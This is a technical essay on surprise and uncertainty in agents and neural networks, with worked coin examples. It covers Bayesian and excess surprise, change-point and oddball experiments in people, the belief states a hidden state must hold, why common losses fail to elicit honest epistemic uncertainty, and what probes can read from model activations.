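Every roll of a fair eight-sided die carries 3 bits of surprise for an agent that knows the die is fair. The agent's entropy is also 3 bits, so its excess surprise is always zero. For a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.081 bits. A tail has 6.56 bits of excess surprise and a head has $-0.066$ bits. If the agent is right about the coin, its average excess surprise is zero.

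If excess surprise stays above zero over many observations, the forecasts are probably wrong. The agent that gives heads a probability of 0.9 but faces a fair coin, for example, averages $1.737 - 0.469 = 1.268$ bits of it per toss. An average of zero is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right. If the outcomes occur with frequencies $q$ and the agent forecasts $p$, the average excess is

$$H(q) - H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

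and these terms can cancel. An agent that keeps forecasting one half for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time always has an excess surprise of exactly zero, because its entropy and its surprise are both 1 bit on every toss. An agent that is too cautious can even have a negative average.

### Surprise at an observation and change of belief

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* collects 18 definitions of surprise and groups them by how much of the agent's belief they require. Some need only the probability the agent gave to the observation. Two of these, the negative logarithm of that probability and one minus the probability, rank any set of observations identically, so the paper calls them indistinguishable. Other definitions, such as squared error, compare the observation with a single predicted value. The rest need the agent's whole belief about the hidden causes of its observations.

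The paper also sorts the definitions by meaning. Earlier writers had separated "puzzlement", or how puzzling an observation is, from "enlightenment", or how much it changes what the agent believes. Bayesian surprise measures enlightenment. If $b(m)$ is the agent's belief in a candidate model $m$ before an observation and $b'(m)$ is its belief afterwards, then

$$B = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b' \,\|\, b) = \sum_m b'(m) \log_2 \frac{b'(m)}{b(m)}.$$

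*Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* notes that some researchers prefer to call this divergence "model updating" and keep the word "surprise" for the negative log probability.

Agents A and B from the earlier coin example both had 1 bit of surprise when the coin landed heads. A, which knew that the coin was fair, does not change its belief, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. B's belief shifts from a uniform density to the density $2\theta$, which favours coins biased towards heads, and its Bayesian surprise is

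$$\int_0^1 2\theta \log_2(2\theta)\, d\theta = 1 - \frac{0.5}{\ln 2} = 0.279 \text{ bits}.$$

A tail would have moved B's belief equally far in the other direction, so the average is also 0.279 bits. This is the same as B's epistemic uncertainty before the toss, and the match is no coincidence. For any belief, averaging Bayesian surprise over the agent's own forecast gives

$$\sum_x p(x) \sum_m p(m \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(m \mid x)}{p(m)} = \sum_{x,m} p(x,m) \log_2 \frac{p(x,m)}{p(x)\,p(m)} = I(X;M).$$

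An agent's epistemic uncertainty is therefore the Bayesian surprise it expects from the next observation. This expectation is an average over the agent's own forecast, so if the forecast is wrong, the average Bayesian surprise it actually experiences may be different.

The order of the two beliefs matters. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* and *VASE* both define Bayesian surprise as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, b')$, with the earlier belief first. For B's first toss, this is 0.443 bits whichever side comes up, so its average is also 0.443 bits, which is not the epistemic uncertainty. Both papers show that Bayesian surprise equals the average surprise of the individual models, weighted by the earlier belief, minus the surprise of the combined forecast (for B, $1.443 - 1$). An agent can therefore compute it without first updating its belief.

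With the later belief first, Bayes' rule gives a different identity:

$$B = s - \sum_m b'(m)\big[-\log_2 p(x \mid m)\big].$$

The subtracted term is how surprising the observation still is, on average, under the models the agent now believes. It can't be negative when outcomes are discrete, so Bayesian surprise can't exceed surprise. An observation therefore has to be surprising to change the agent's belief much, though even a very surprising one may not change it at all.

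### The swapped coin

If an agent knows that a coin has a fixed 99% chance of landing heads, a tail carries 6.64 bits of surprise, but the entropy of the next toss stays at 0.081 bits.

Now suppose there was a 1% chance that someone had swapped the coin for a fair one before the toss. The probability of a tail was $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.0149$, so a tail carries 6.07 bits. The swap accounts for 0.005 of that probability, so seeing a tail raises the probability of a swap from 1% to $0.005/0.0149$, or about 34%. If nobody touches the coin again, the next toss has a 17% chance of landing tails, and its entropy is 0.668 bits, up from 0.112 bits for the first toss.

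The table adds a case in which the replacement coin would have had two tails.

| What the agent knew before the tail | Surprise (bits) | Excess surprise (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy of the next toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the coin | 6.64 | 6.56 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 1% chance of a swap for a fair coin | 6.07 | 5.96 | 1.32 | 0.112 | 0.668 |
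| 1% chance of a swap for a two-tailed coin | 5.65 | 5.51 | 2.35 | 0.141 | 1.000 |

The less surprising the tail, the more uncertain the agent is afterwards. A replacement coin that lands tails more often makes a tail less surprising but stronger evidence of a swap. Subtracting the entropy from the surprise doesn't help, because the cases stay in the same order.

To judge whether the coin has changed, the agent needs the ratio of the tail's probability with a swap to its probability without one. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* calls this ratio the Bayes factor surprise. For the fair replacement, it is $0.5/0.01 = 50$. The odds of a swap were 1 to 99 before the toss, so they are 50 to 99 afterwards, which again gives a 34% probability of a swap. If the agent had ruled out a swap, the odds would have started at zero and stayed there, however large the ratio.

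Experiments often cannot separate this ratio from ordinary surprise. If every observation is equally likely after a change, both measures rank observations the same way. Of the 13 earlier experimental set-ups that the taxonomy tabulates, 11 have this property. A brain signal that rises with surprise in one of those 11 might equally be a response to evidence of change.

In the fair-replacement case, more than half of the rise in entropy is aleatoric. The aleatoric part rises from 0.090 to 0.389 bits because a fair coin is noisier than the original, and the epistemic part rises from 0.022 to 0.278 bits. A second tail would carry only 2.52 bits of surprise and raise the probability of a swap to 96%. For the agent that has ruled out a swap, a second tail would be as surprising as the first.

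### Noise and change

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, suggested that the brain uses different chemicals to signal uncertainty in these two situations. In their theory, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, which comes from the known unreliability of predictions. Norepinephrine signals unexpected uncertainty, which comes from large changes that violate the agent's expectations. Dayan and Yu (2002) had developed the idea earlier in *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty*, where they conceded that "expected uncertainty" sounds like an oxymoron.

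Expected uncertainty is close to aleatoric uncertainty. The agent whose coin cannot change has 0.081 bits of expected uncertainty both before and after it sees a tail. Unexpected uncertainty is closer to ignorance about the situation, such as doubt, after a tail, about which coin is on the table. It is a state that may follow a surprise and outlast it, despite its name.

A single chemical may not neatly separate a surprising event from a state of uncertainty. In *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, Dayan and Yu acknowledged that their theory had dealt with timescales of minutes or longer, whereas familiar stimuli in well-learned tasks also trigger brief bursts of norepinephrine. The abstract of a 2016 study by Marshall and colleagues, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*, links noradrenaline (another name for norepinephrine) to learning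 about unexpected changes. It describes acetylcholine as balancing two explanations of uncertainty, chance within a stable context and a switch of context.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, put the same problem in terms of rewards. An agent tries to estimate an average reward that drifts over time, and each reward it receives is the current average plus noise. Let $v$ be the variance of the drift per step, called volatility, $n$ the variance of the noise, and $u$ the variance of the agent's belief about the average. If the agent knows $v$ and $n$, the best method is the Kalman filter, which moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new reward:

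$$\alpha = \frac{u+v}{u+v+n}, \qquad u_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)(u+v).$$

The denominator is the variance of the agent's forecast for the next reward, and the numerator is the part that comes from not knowing the current average. So the learning rate $\alpha$ is the epistemic share of the predictive variance. With the parameter values that Piray and Daw used in their simulations, the equations settle at the following values:

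| Volatility $v$ | Noise $n$ | Variance of the forecast | Part from not knowing the average | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.19 | 2.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

Tripling either the volatility or the noise makes rewards harder to predict and therefore more surprising on average. But the agent should learn faster when volatility increases and more slowly when noise increases.

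Neither equation contains the reward the agent received. A reward far from the forecast moves the agent's estimate a long way, but leaves the agent exactly as uncertain as a reward that matched the forecast would. Surprise can affect uncertainty in this setting only if the agent also has to estimate the volatility or the noise level.

One surprising reward is not enough to distinguish volatility from noise. If the average reward has moved, later rewards tend to stay near the new level, whereas after a burst of noise they tend to return to the old one. Volatility therefore increases the correlation between consecutive rewards, and noise decreases it. Piray and Daw built a model that uses this difference to estimate both at once. When they disabled its ability to detect noise, it treated noise as volatility and learned too fast. They suggest that something similar happens in anxiety disorders,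 though their evidence comes from simulations of earlier experiments.

Piray and Daw cite several experiments in which people learned faster when the environment was more volatile, but the effect does not always appear. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no significant difference in average learning rates between stable and volatile blocks of trials with one method of fitting its models. It suggests that the unequal lengths of the blocks (120 and 170 trials) may explain this.

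### Change points and oddballs in people

Psychologists study the difference between noise and change by mixing two kinds of surprising event. After a change point, observations follow a new pattern. An oddball is a one-off, after which the old pattern continues. People should revise their expectations after a change point but not after an oddball. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* found that oddballs led people to learn less, although greater surprise usually calls for more learning.

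In some experiments, people have to work out whether a surprising outcome reflects a change or chance. Participants in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* saw a shape and heard a tone on each trial, and had to judge whether shapes or tones currently predicted wins and losses. The answer changed five or six times in 60 trials. Even the relevant cue was right only 90% of the time, so those trials would also include about six misleading outcomes on average. An unexpected loss was therefore weak evidence of a change.

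O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate*, instead told people which surprises mattered. Their 17 volunteers looked at a central cross, then moved their eyes as quickly as possible to a dot that appeared on a circle around it. For 10 to 20 trials, most dots clustered around one angle, so people could prepare. Then the cluster moved and the dots changed colour. On a quarter of trials, a grey dot appeared at a random point on the circle. The volunteers knew that a new colour meant they should forget the old cluster, and that a grey dot did not predict where later dots would appear.

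The researchers ran an ideal Bayesian learner on the same sequences of dots. For each trial, they calculated the learner's surprise at the dot's location and the divergence between its forecasts of location before and after updating. (In the taxonomy, a change in the forecast is "postdictive surprise", as distinct from a change in the belief about hidden causes.) Surprise and updating shared only about 15% of their variance, so the researchers could estimate their effects separately.

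People's eyes took longer to reach a dot in an unexpected place, whether or not it marked a change. On the trial after a grey dot, their eyes reached the target in 408 milliseconds on average, which was not significantly different from the 402 on ordinary trials. This suggests that people had not revised their expectations. They also looked longer at the first dot of a new colour than at grey or ordinary dots.

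Pupils were wider with greater surprise between 540 and 908 milliseconds after the dot appeared, and narrower with more updating between 730 and 1,240 milliseconds. O'Reilly and colleagues found a similar pattern in another 18 people who kept their eyes on the centre, so eye movements probably do not explain the pattern. In the brain scans, activity in the posterior parietal cortex rose with surprise. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose with updating but showed no significant effect of surprise.

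O'Reilly and colleagues had not expected updating to narrow the pupils, because earlier work had linked wide pupils to learning and uncertainty. Their explanation is that the first dot of a new colour both signals the change and gives information about the new cluster, which reduces uncertainty. The dot does seem to leave people less uncertain than if they knew only that the cluster had moved. But they were probably still less sure of the next location than at the end of the previous run, since they had seen only one dot from the new cluster.

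The experiment is good evidence that people can be surprised without changing their expectations. It is less informative about how they recognise a change, because the colours identified changes for them. The behavioural separation was also incomplete, since surprise and updating each affected all three eye-movement times when the researchers analysed them together. Other brain studies have produced conflicting results about the anterior cingulate. According to *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, two linked it to updating, but another linked it to surprise and found no region that responded to updating alone.

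*Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* provides some evidence on timing. It recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people felt sequences of stimuli. One measure of surprise takes confidence into account, and the brain could compute it before revising its belief. This measure matched activity from about 70 milliseconds after a stimulus. Bayesian surprise, which depends on the revised belief, matched a weaker signal between 140 and 180 milliseconds.

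### When surprise predicts later uncertainty

A surprise makes an agent more uncertain only if the agent already gives some probability to another model under which the observation was more likely. That model must still apply to the next observation, so a one-off outlier (an "oddball") does not raise uncertainty. Giving the model more weight must also widen the forecast.

An agent's forecast can become more certain even when its belief changes a great deal. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a coin has two heads and gives the other 1% to two tails. It gives heads a probability of 99%, so a tail carries 6.64 bits of surprise, just as it did for the coin that nobody could change. But this time a tail proves that the coin has two tails, so the entropy of the next toss falls from 0.081 bits to zero. The Bayesian surprise is also 6.64 bits, the largest value possible here. So we can't tell even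 from a measure of belief change whether the agent has become more or less certain.

If a coin never changes, an agent can't expect observing a toss to make it more uncertain about the next one. In the fair-replacement case, a tail raises the entropy from 0.112 bits to 0.668, but a head, which is far more likely, lowers it to 0.097, so the average after the toss is 0.105. If someone might swap the coin again at any time, though, the agent's uncertainty can grow without any surprise while it isn't watching.

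A network with fixed weights can respond to evidence of a swap only if training has taught it to. Training on tasks with change points might do this. A network that has learned to always give heads a probability of 99% will average 3.33 bits of surprise per toss of a fair coin, but the entropy of its forecast will stay at 0.081 bits.

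## What must a hidden state contain?

When an agent's weights are fixed, any information its hidden state drops is lost for the rest of the episode. Training a network to minimise average surprise therefore limits what its hidden state can drop. The state has to record ignorance about the situation, even when that ignorance doesn't affect the next forecast, but it doesn't have to record ignorance left over from training.

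### Histories with different futures

Call everything the agent has observed so far its history. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that allows forecasts as good as those from the full history. Formally, $\phi$ is sufficient if, for every history $x_{1:t}$,

$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots \mid x_{1:t}) = P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots \mid \phi(x_{1:t})).$$

For a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails so far are sufficient, because the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias. The full list of tosses is also sufficient, but it stores the order unnecessarily. A minimal sufficient statistic merges two histories exactly when they imply the same distribution over future observations.

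The hidden state of an optimal predictor has to be a sufficient statistic. Suppose histories $a$ and $b$ lead to the same hidden state. The next state depends only on this one and on the next observation, so the two histories stay merged after any common continuation, as Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, set out formally. Now suppose $a$ and $b$ imply different futures. The probability of a sequence is a product of next-step probabilities, so somewhere along some continuation the correct next-step forecasts must differ. The network can make only one forecast there, so its average surprise is higher than necessary. (This assumes that both histories and the continuation occur in training, and that episodes last long enough to reach the point where the forecasts differ.)

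So the state may need information that doesn't affect the agent's current output. Feng and Meng's example is an agent that reports how many of the last $n$ bits were ones. With $n = 100$, the count fits in 7 bits. But to update it, the agent has to subtract the bit leaving the window, so it must store all 100 bits to keep the count exact.

When the environment has unseen states, the usual sufficient statistic is the belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the update rule for a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol at each move. Let $\eta$ be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the agent sees $x$, its belief becomes

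$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the agent had given to $x$, so its negative logarithm is the surprise. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) has the corresponding rule for agents that act, in which the matrix also depends on the action.

Shai and colleagues illustrate the rule with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. To an observer who knows the pattern but starts at an unknown point in it, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next after either "01" or "10". "01" can only be the fixed part of the pattern, so the next symbol is the random bit. "10" is equally likely to be the fixed 1 followed by a random 0, in which case the next symbol is 0, or a random 1 followed by the fixed 0, in which case it is 1. The 1 bit of predictive entropy is therefore all aleatoric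 after "01" and all epistemic after "10". An observer who saw "10" will also know its place in the pattern after one more symbol, so the two histories imply different futures and an optimal predictor has to distinguish them.

A belief state can contain more information than prediction requires. If each sequence is as likely from one unseen state as from another, the way the belief divides probability between those two states never affects a forecast, and a network can discard that information without predicting any worse.

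### Two coins in one network

The same argument applies to agent A, which knows that its coin is fair, and agent B, which knows nothing about its coin's bias. They agree about the next toss but not about the next two. For any belief about a coin's bias $\theta$,

$$P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2 = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] - \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The joint forecast for two tosses therefore reveals the variance of the belief, which next-step entropy does not show. The table gives some cases in which the next toss has 1 bit of entropy.

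| What the agent knows | Heads next | Heads after one more head | Two heads in a row | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Nothing about the bias | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.279 |
| One head and one tail | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.158 |
| Five of each | 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.269 | 0.058 |
| Ten of each | 0.5 | 0.522 | 0.261 | 0.032 |

Suppose one network plays both A and B, and each episode opens with a cue that indicates whether the coin is fair or has a bias drawn uniformly at random. The two cues are equally common. If the network's state doesn't record the cue, the network must give the same forecast after a first head in both cases. The best single forecast is a $\tfrac{7}{12}$ probability of heads, halfway between $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Compared with using the cue, this adds an average of 0.021 bits of surprise on the second toss, and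 the increase is the same after a first tail. Even if the network makes the best possible use of the tosses, the extra surprise adds up to 0.21 bits over ten tosses. The total can never exceed 1 bit, which is the information in the cue.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, prove a general bound of this kind. Their agent updates its state after each observation, using only its previous state and the new observation. We score it only on next-step forecasts. If, from some time onwards, the total surprise of those forecasts exceeds that of ideal forecasts by at most $\varepsilon$, then the agent's state at that time has lost at most $\varepsilon$ of the history's information about the joint future. So an agent with near-ideal next-step forecasts must retain nearly all the information from the history that joint predictions need, even if we never ask it for them.

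The bound also shows that training may only weakly favor keeping the cue. A network that falls 0.21 bits short of ideal over ten tosses might have discarded it entirely. On the last toss of an episode, the network can also merge A and B, because no later forecast depends on the difference between them.

The argument also doesn't require the state to contain a number such as 0.279. A state that stores the counts of heads and tails determines the epistemic uncertainty, but the formula is complicated, so a probe that takes weighted sums might recover the counts and miss the uncertainty.

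### Belief states in trained networks

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network in agent B's situation. The network had 20 LSTM cells (long short-term memory, a common recurrent design) and received sequences of ten tosses, each sequence from a coin with a new, unknown bias. The loss was the surprise at each toss, and the network was never given the bias.

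The ideal predictor for this task gives heads a probability of $(n_H+1)/(t+2)$ after $n_H$ heads in $t$ tosses. Its minimal states form a grid, with one point for each pair of head and tail counts. When Ortega and colleagues plotted the network's hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most, they found a very similar grid, in which the states for "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" nearly coincide. The points with equal numbers of heads and tails all give a forecast of one half, but they lie in different places. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) later found that networks trained on several prediction and betting tasks shared much of their computational structure with ideal Bayesian agents.

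Theory predicts this for a network that reaches the optimum. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that some setting of the weights must be able to represent the ideal predictor and that training must find it, and that neither is guaranteed. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) sets the same two conditions for its version of the result. Ortega and colleagues add that the network may behave unpredictably on sequences longer than those it trained on.

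The theory requires less of transformers than it seems to. A transformer keeps the vectors it computed at earlier positions and can use them later, and Feng and Meng count any such store as part of the state. The whole store must be sufficient, but the residual stream at a single position could in principle hold only the information needed for the next forecast, because the model can compute the rest from the earlier tokens at later positions.

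Shai and colleagues trained transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the ideal belief state. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal, and the map recovered it from the 64-dimensional residual stream at the last layer. The recovered pattern emerged gradually during training, and it collapsed to a point when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

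In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so it is a poor test of whether a network keeps information beyond the next forecast. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The residual streams of all the layers together represented these beliefs accurately, but the last layer alone did not. Distances between ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the represented ones, while distances between next-symbol forecasts explained 31%. The transformer seems to keep the extra information in its earlier layers and drop it before the output.

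*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that such geometry matters because the belief vector determines the probabilities of futures of any length, so contexts with nearby vectors must imply similar futures.

These transformers had trained on the same processes they were tested on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had to work out the process from the prompt as well as track its current state, so their uncertainty about each was ignorance about the situation. Their forecasts improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From the last 5,000 positions, linear probes recovered the belief state with a best $R^2$ (the share of variance explained)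 between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. In theory, beliefs hold more information than the next-letter forecast for some processes, but not for Mess3. The probes found extra information where the theory predicts it and none for Mess3.

A high $R^2$ can overstate how well a model tracks beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text governed by a hidden variable with eight values, and could read the ideal belief from the model's residual stream. But a control model that had seen the eight values just as often came within about 0.08 of the first model's $R^2$, apparently without having learned how one value leads to the next. After enough text, the ideal belief puts almost all its probability on one value, so a model that only recognises the current value will match it most of the time.

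### Why the argument stops at training

The coin network has to track its ignorance about each coin because it is trained on many coins. If its hidden state confuses ignorance with knowledge, its forecasts later in the same episode get worse, and the loss includes those forecasts. The loss does not penalize the network in this way for failing to track the ignorance that remains after training. Training happens once, on one dataset, and no example comes from a world where the same data appeared but the truth was different.

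Suppose a network learns to answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions. One question appeared twice in training, with one "yes" and one "no". Another appeared 2,000 times, with 1,000 of each. For a question with $n_1$ yeses and $n_0$ noes, the total surprise is

$$-n_1 \log_2 p - n_0 \log_2 (1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = n_1/(n_1+n_0)$. That is one half for both questions. A Bayesian who started from a uniform belief would have 0.158 bits of epistemic uncertainty about the first question and 0.0004 about the second, but the network gets the same loss per answer whether or not its hidden state reflects this. (The loss does rise more steeply around its minimum for the question with more data. That steepness is a property of the loss and the weights, and the network does not compute it when it answers.)

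To try to represent epistemic uncertainty explicitly, one could have the network output a distribution $Q$ over the probability $\theta$, such as a beta distribution, instead of a single probability. Training then needs a loss that compares $Q$ with the observed answer. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the losses in use at the time give the wrong incentives.

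The two coins show why. If we first average $\theta$ over $Q$ and then compute the surprise at a head, the uniform distribution and the point mass at one half both score $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit, so the loss cannot tell them apart. If we instead compute the surprise for each $\theta$ and then average, the point mass still scores 1 bit, but the uniform distribution scores

$$\int_0^1 -\log_2 \theta \, d\theta = \frac{1}{\ln 2} = 1.443 \text{ bits}.$$

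A network can therefore lower this loss by claiming to know that the coin is fair.

A common remedy is to add a penalty for confidence, for instance $\lambda$ times the divergence of $Q$ from the uniform distribution. With natural logarithms, and with the penalty applied to every example, the best report for a question answered "yes" with frequency $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{\lambda},\; 1 + \frac{1-f}{\lambda}\right).$$

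The number of examples does not appear. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the network should report Beta(2,2), with 0.158 bits of epistemic uncertainty, for both questions. This uncertainty is right for the question it saw twice but far too high for the other. The correct $\lambda$ is one divided by the number of examples, so the researcher would have to know in advance how much data supports each answer, which is what the network was supposed to report.

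In 2023 the same three researchers published a more general result in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They concluded that no loss of this type encourages honest reports of epistemic uncertainty in the way that ordinary surprise encourages honest probabilities. For the coins the argument is short. Let $L(Q, x)$ be any loss for reporting $Q$ when the outcome is $x$. An agent whose average $\theta$ is $\bar\theta$ expects to lose

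$$\bar\theta\, L(Q, \text{heads}) + (1-\bar\theta)\, L(Q, \text{tails}).$$

The expected loss of a report depends only on the mean of the agent's belief. A and B both have $\bar\theta = \tfrac12$, so any report has the same expected loss for both. If A does best only by reporting honestly, then B also does best by giving A's report.

### Asking for two answers

This proof depends on scoring one outcome at a time. For two tosses of the same coin, A and B assign different probabilities to two heads. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. The network predicts two independent answers to the same question, receiving the first as input before it predicts the second. If it has already learned the probabilities, the first answer doesn't help it predict the second, so a forecast that moves towards the first answer shows that it hadn't learned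 them.

B's forecast for heads moves from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac23$ after one head, which gives a variance of $\tfrac12(\tfrac23 - \tfrac12) = \tfrac1{12}$. If a network's forecasts for pairs are calibrated, then across all the questions where it makes these same two forecasts, $\tfrac1{12}$ is also the average squared distance between its forecast of $\tfrac12$ and the true probabilities. So the researcher can find out how far off the network's probabilities are on average without knowing the true ones.

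When the network sees the first answer before predicting the second, each question becomes a short episode, and the first answer can reduce the ignorance that training left. The argument about histories with different futures then applies again, because predicting the second answer well requires the network to treat questions it has learned have even odds differently from questions it has learned nothing about.

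Two answers do not determine the whole belief. Suppose one belief about a coin's bias is uniform, and another gives equal odds to 0.211 and 0.789. Both give probability $\tfrac12$ for one head, $\tfrac13$ for two in a row and $\tfrac14$ for three. They first differ at four heads, where the uniform belief gives 0.2 and the other gives 0.194. Their aleatoric parts are 0.721 and 0.744 bits, so predictions for pairs of flips determine the variance of the bias exactly but do not quite determine how the entropy splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

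*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* generalises the idea to any number of answers. Its predictor outputs a mixture, which is a distribution over possible answer probabilities. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if the true answer probabilities, across all inputs that receive a given mixture, follow that mixture. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true entropy over those inputs. With $k$ independent answers per input, one can check the mixture's forecasts for groups of $k$ answers. Calibration on these groups approaches full higher-order calibration as $k$ grows.

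Both methods need independently drawn answers to the same input, which most training sets lack. A web page that gives someone's birthplace twice doesn't qualify, because the second mention repeats the first. The same is true of a report that gives the result of a coin toss twice. The guarantees also hold only on average over inputs like those used for calibration, so they may fail on unfamiliar questions, where ignorance is likely to be greatest.

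A related approach is to test a system's joint prediction of the answers to several different questions. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) scored trained systems on their joint predictions of ten labels and found clear differences in quality that their scores on single labels had not shown. Ordinary training had not made all of the systems good at joint prediction.

### Contents, readouts and use

None of this rules out that a hidden state contains information about ignorance left by training. Ortega and colleagues stress that minimising surprise does not make the state minimal, and that runs from different random starting points can produce different states. Zhang and Xu (2026) show in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* that if a state has $d$ dimensions and the distinctions that matter to the future take up $k$ of them, at most $d - k$ independent directions can be erased without changing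 any forecast. In a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, the remaining directions could hold a great deal of information, including signs of whether a name or a topic was familiar from training. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network's state contains such signs.

An agent that learns from reward may keep less information than a predictor. The best achievable reward depends on the history only through the belief state, and it need not depend on all of that state. If the agent is rewarded for a single guess at the next toss, A and B are in the same position and their states can merge. Wen and colleagues describe a case where such states must stay separate. An agent chooses repeatedly between ordinary options, which give a reward of 1 or 0 at even odds each time, and one unknown option, which is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time. Over ten choices,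 the ordinary options give 5 on average. Trying the unknown option first, and staying with it only if it gives 1, averages $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 4.5 = 7.25$. Every option has a one-half probability of giving 1 on the first try, so an agent that tracked only next-step probabilities would have no reason to try the unknown option. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that the hidden states of their reward-trained networks lost information about variables irrelevant to control as the networks learned.

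What a researcher can learn from a hidden state has a ceiling too. Let $V$ be anything one would like to know, $h$ the hidden state, and $U$ any number computed from $h$. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(V; U) \le I(V; h).$$

Processing can lose information about $V$ but cannot create it. The network computes its forecast from $h$, so neither the forecast nor any score derived from it, such as its entropy, can contain more information about $V$ than $h$ does. In the two-cue example, a state that distinguishes the cues carries 1 bit about which one appeared, while the forecast for the first toss carries none. A probe on the state can therefore separate chance from ignorance in this example, but no formula applied to that forecast can. Fitting the probe determines how it reads the state and does not add to the state's information about a new input.

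Liang and colleagues apply this reasoning to four successive stages in a language model: the updates each component adds to the residual stream, the hidden state, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. They trained probes at each stage to predict whether an answer was correct and evaluated them by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. For one version of Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden-state probe scored 0.965 on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and the token-probability probe scored 0.929. On multiple-choice questions, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.807 and 0.803.

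The inequality applies to the information an unlimited decoder could extract, and a real probe may extract less. On PopQA, the probe on the separate component updates scored 0.960, slightly below the probe on the hidden state, even though the updates sum to the hidden state and so contain all its information. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B forecast the next letter about as well as a predictor that uses only the last few letters (typically three to five). Yet for most combinations of language model and process, a readout fitted to the activations forecast better than the model's own output, so some of the useful information never reached the output. The same study also provides evidence that the models use the encoded belief.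 Replacing the part of the residual stream that encoded the belief with the encoding of an unrelated belief made forecasts much worse, while replacements that preserved the right belief did little harm. It remains unresolved whether the models use the part of the belief that has no effect on the next letter, which in the two-coin example is the part that separates ignorance from chance.

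## Which measurements stand for which kind?

To find out which kind of uncertainty a hidden state tracks, researchers need a value for each kind to compare it with. For the coins, a formula gives this value. For a network trained on photographs or text, nobody knows the true process or has a belief over all the models that might describe it. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are computable numbers that should rise and fall with the kind of uncertainty being studied, though most also respond to other things.

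### Proxies from a single network

The proxy that takes the least compute is the entropy of the network's output, which needs only one pass through the network. It measures predictive uncertainty, with chance and ignorance mixed together. For language models, researchers often compute it over meanings instead of strings and call it semantic entropy. Output entropy also depends on how the network's scores are converted into probabilities. Engineers often divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, to improve calibration. If two answers have scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy is 0.527 bits. At a temperature of 2, the entropy is 0.840 bits, although the input and weights are the same.

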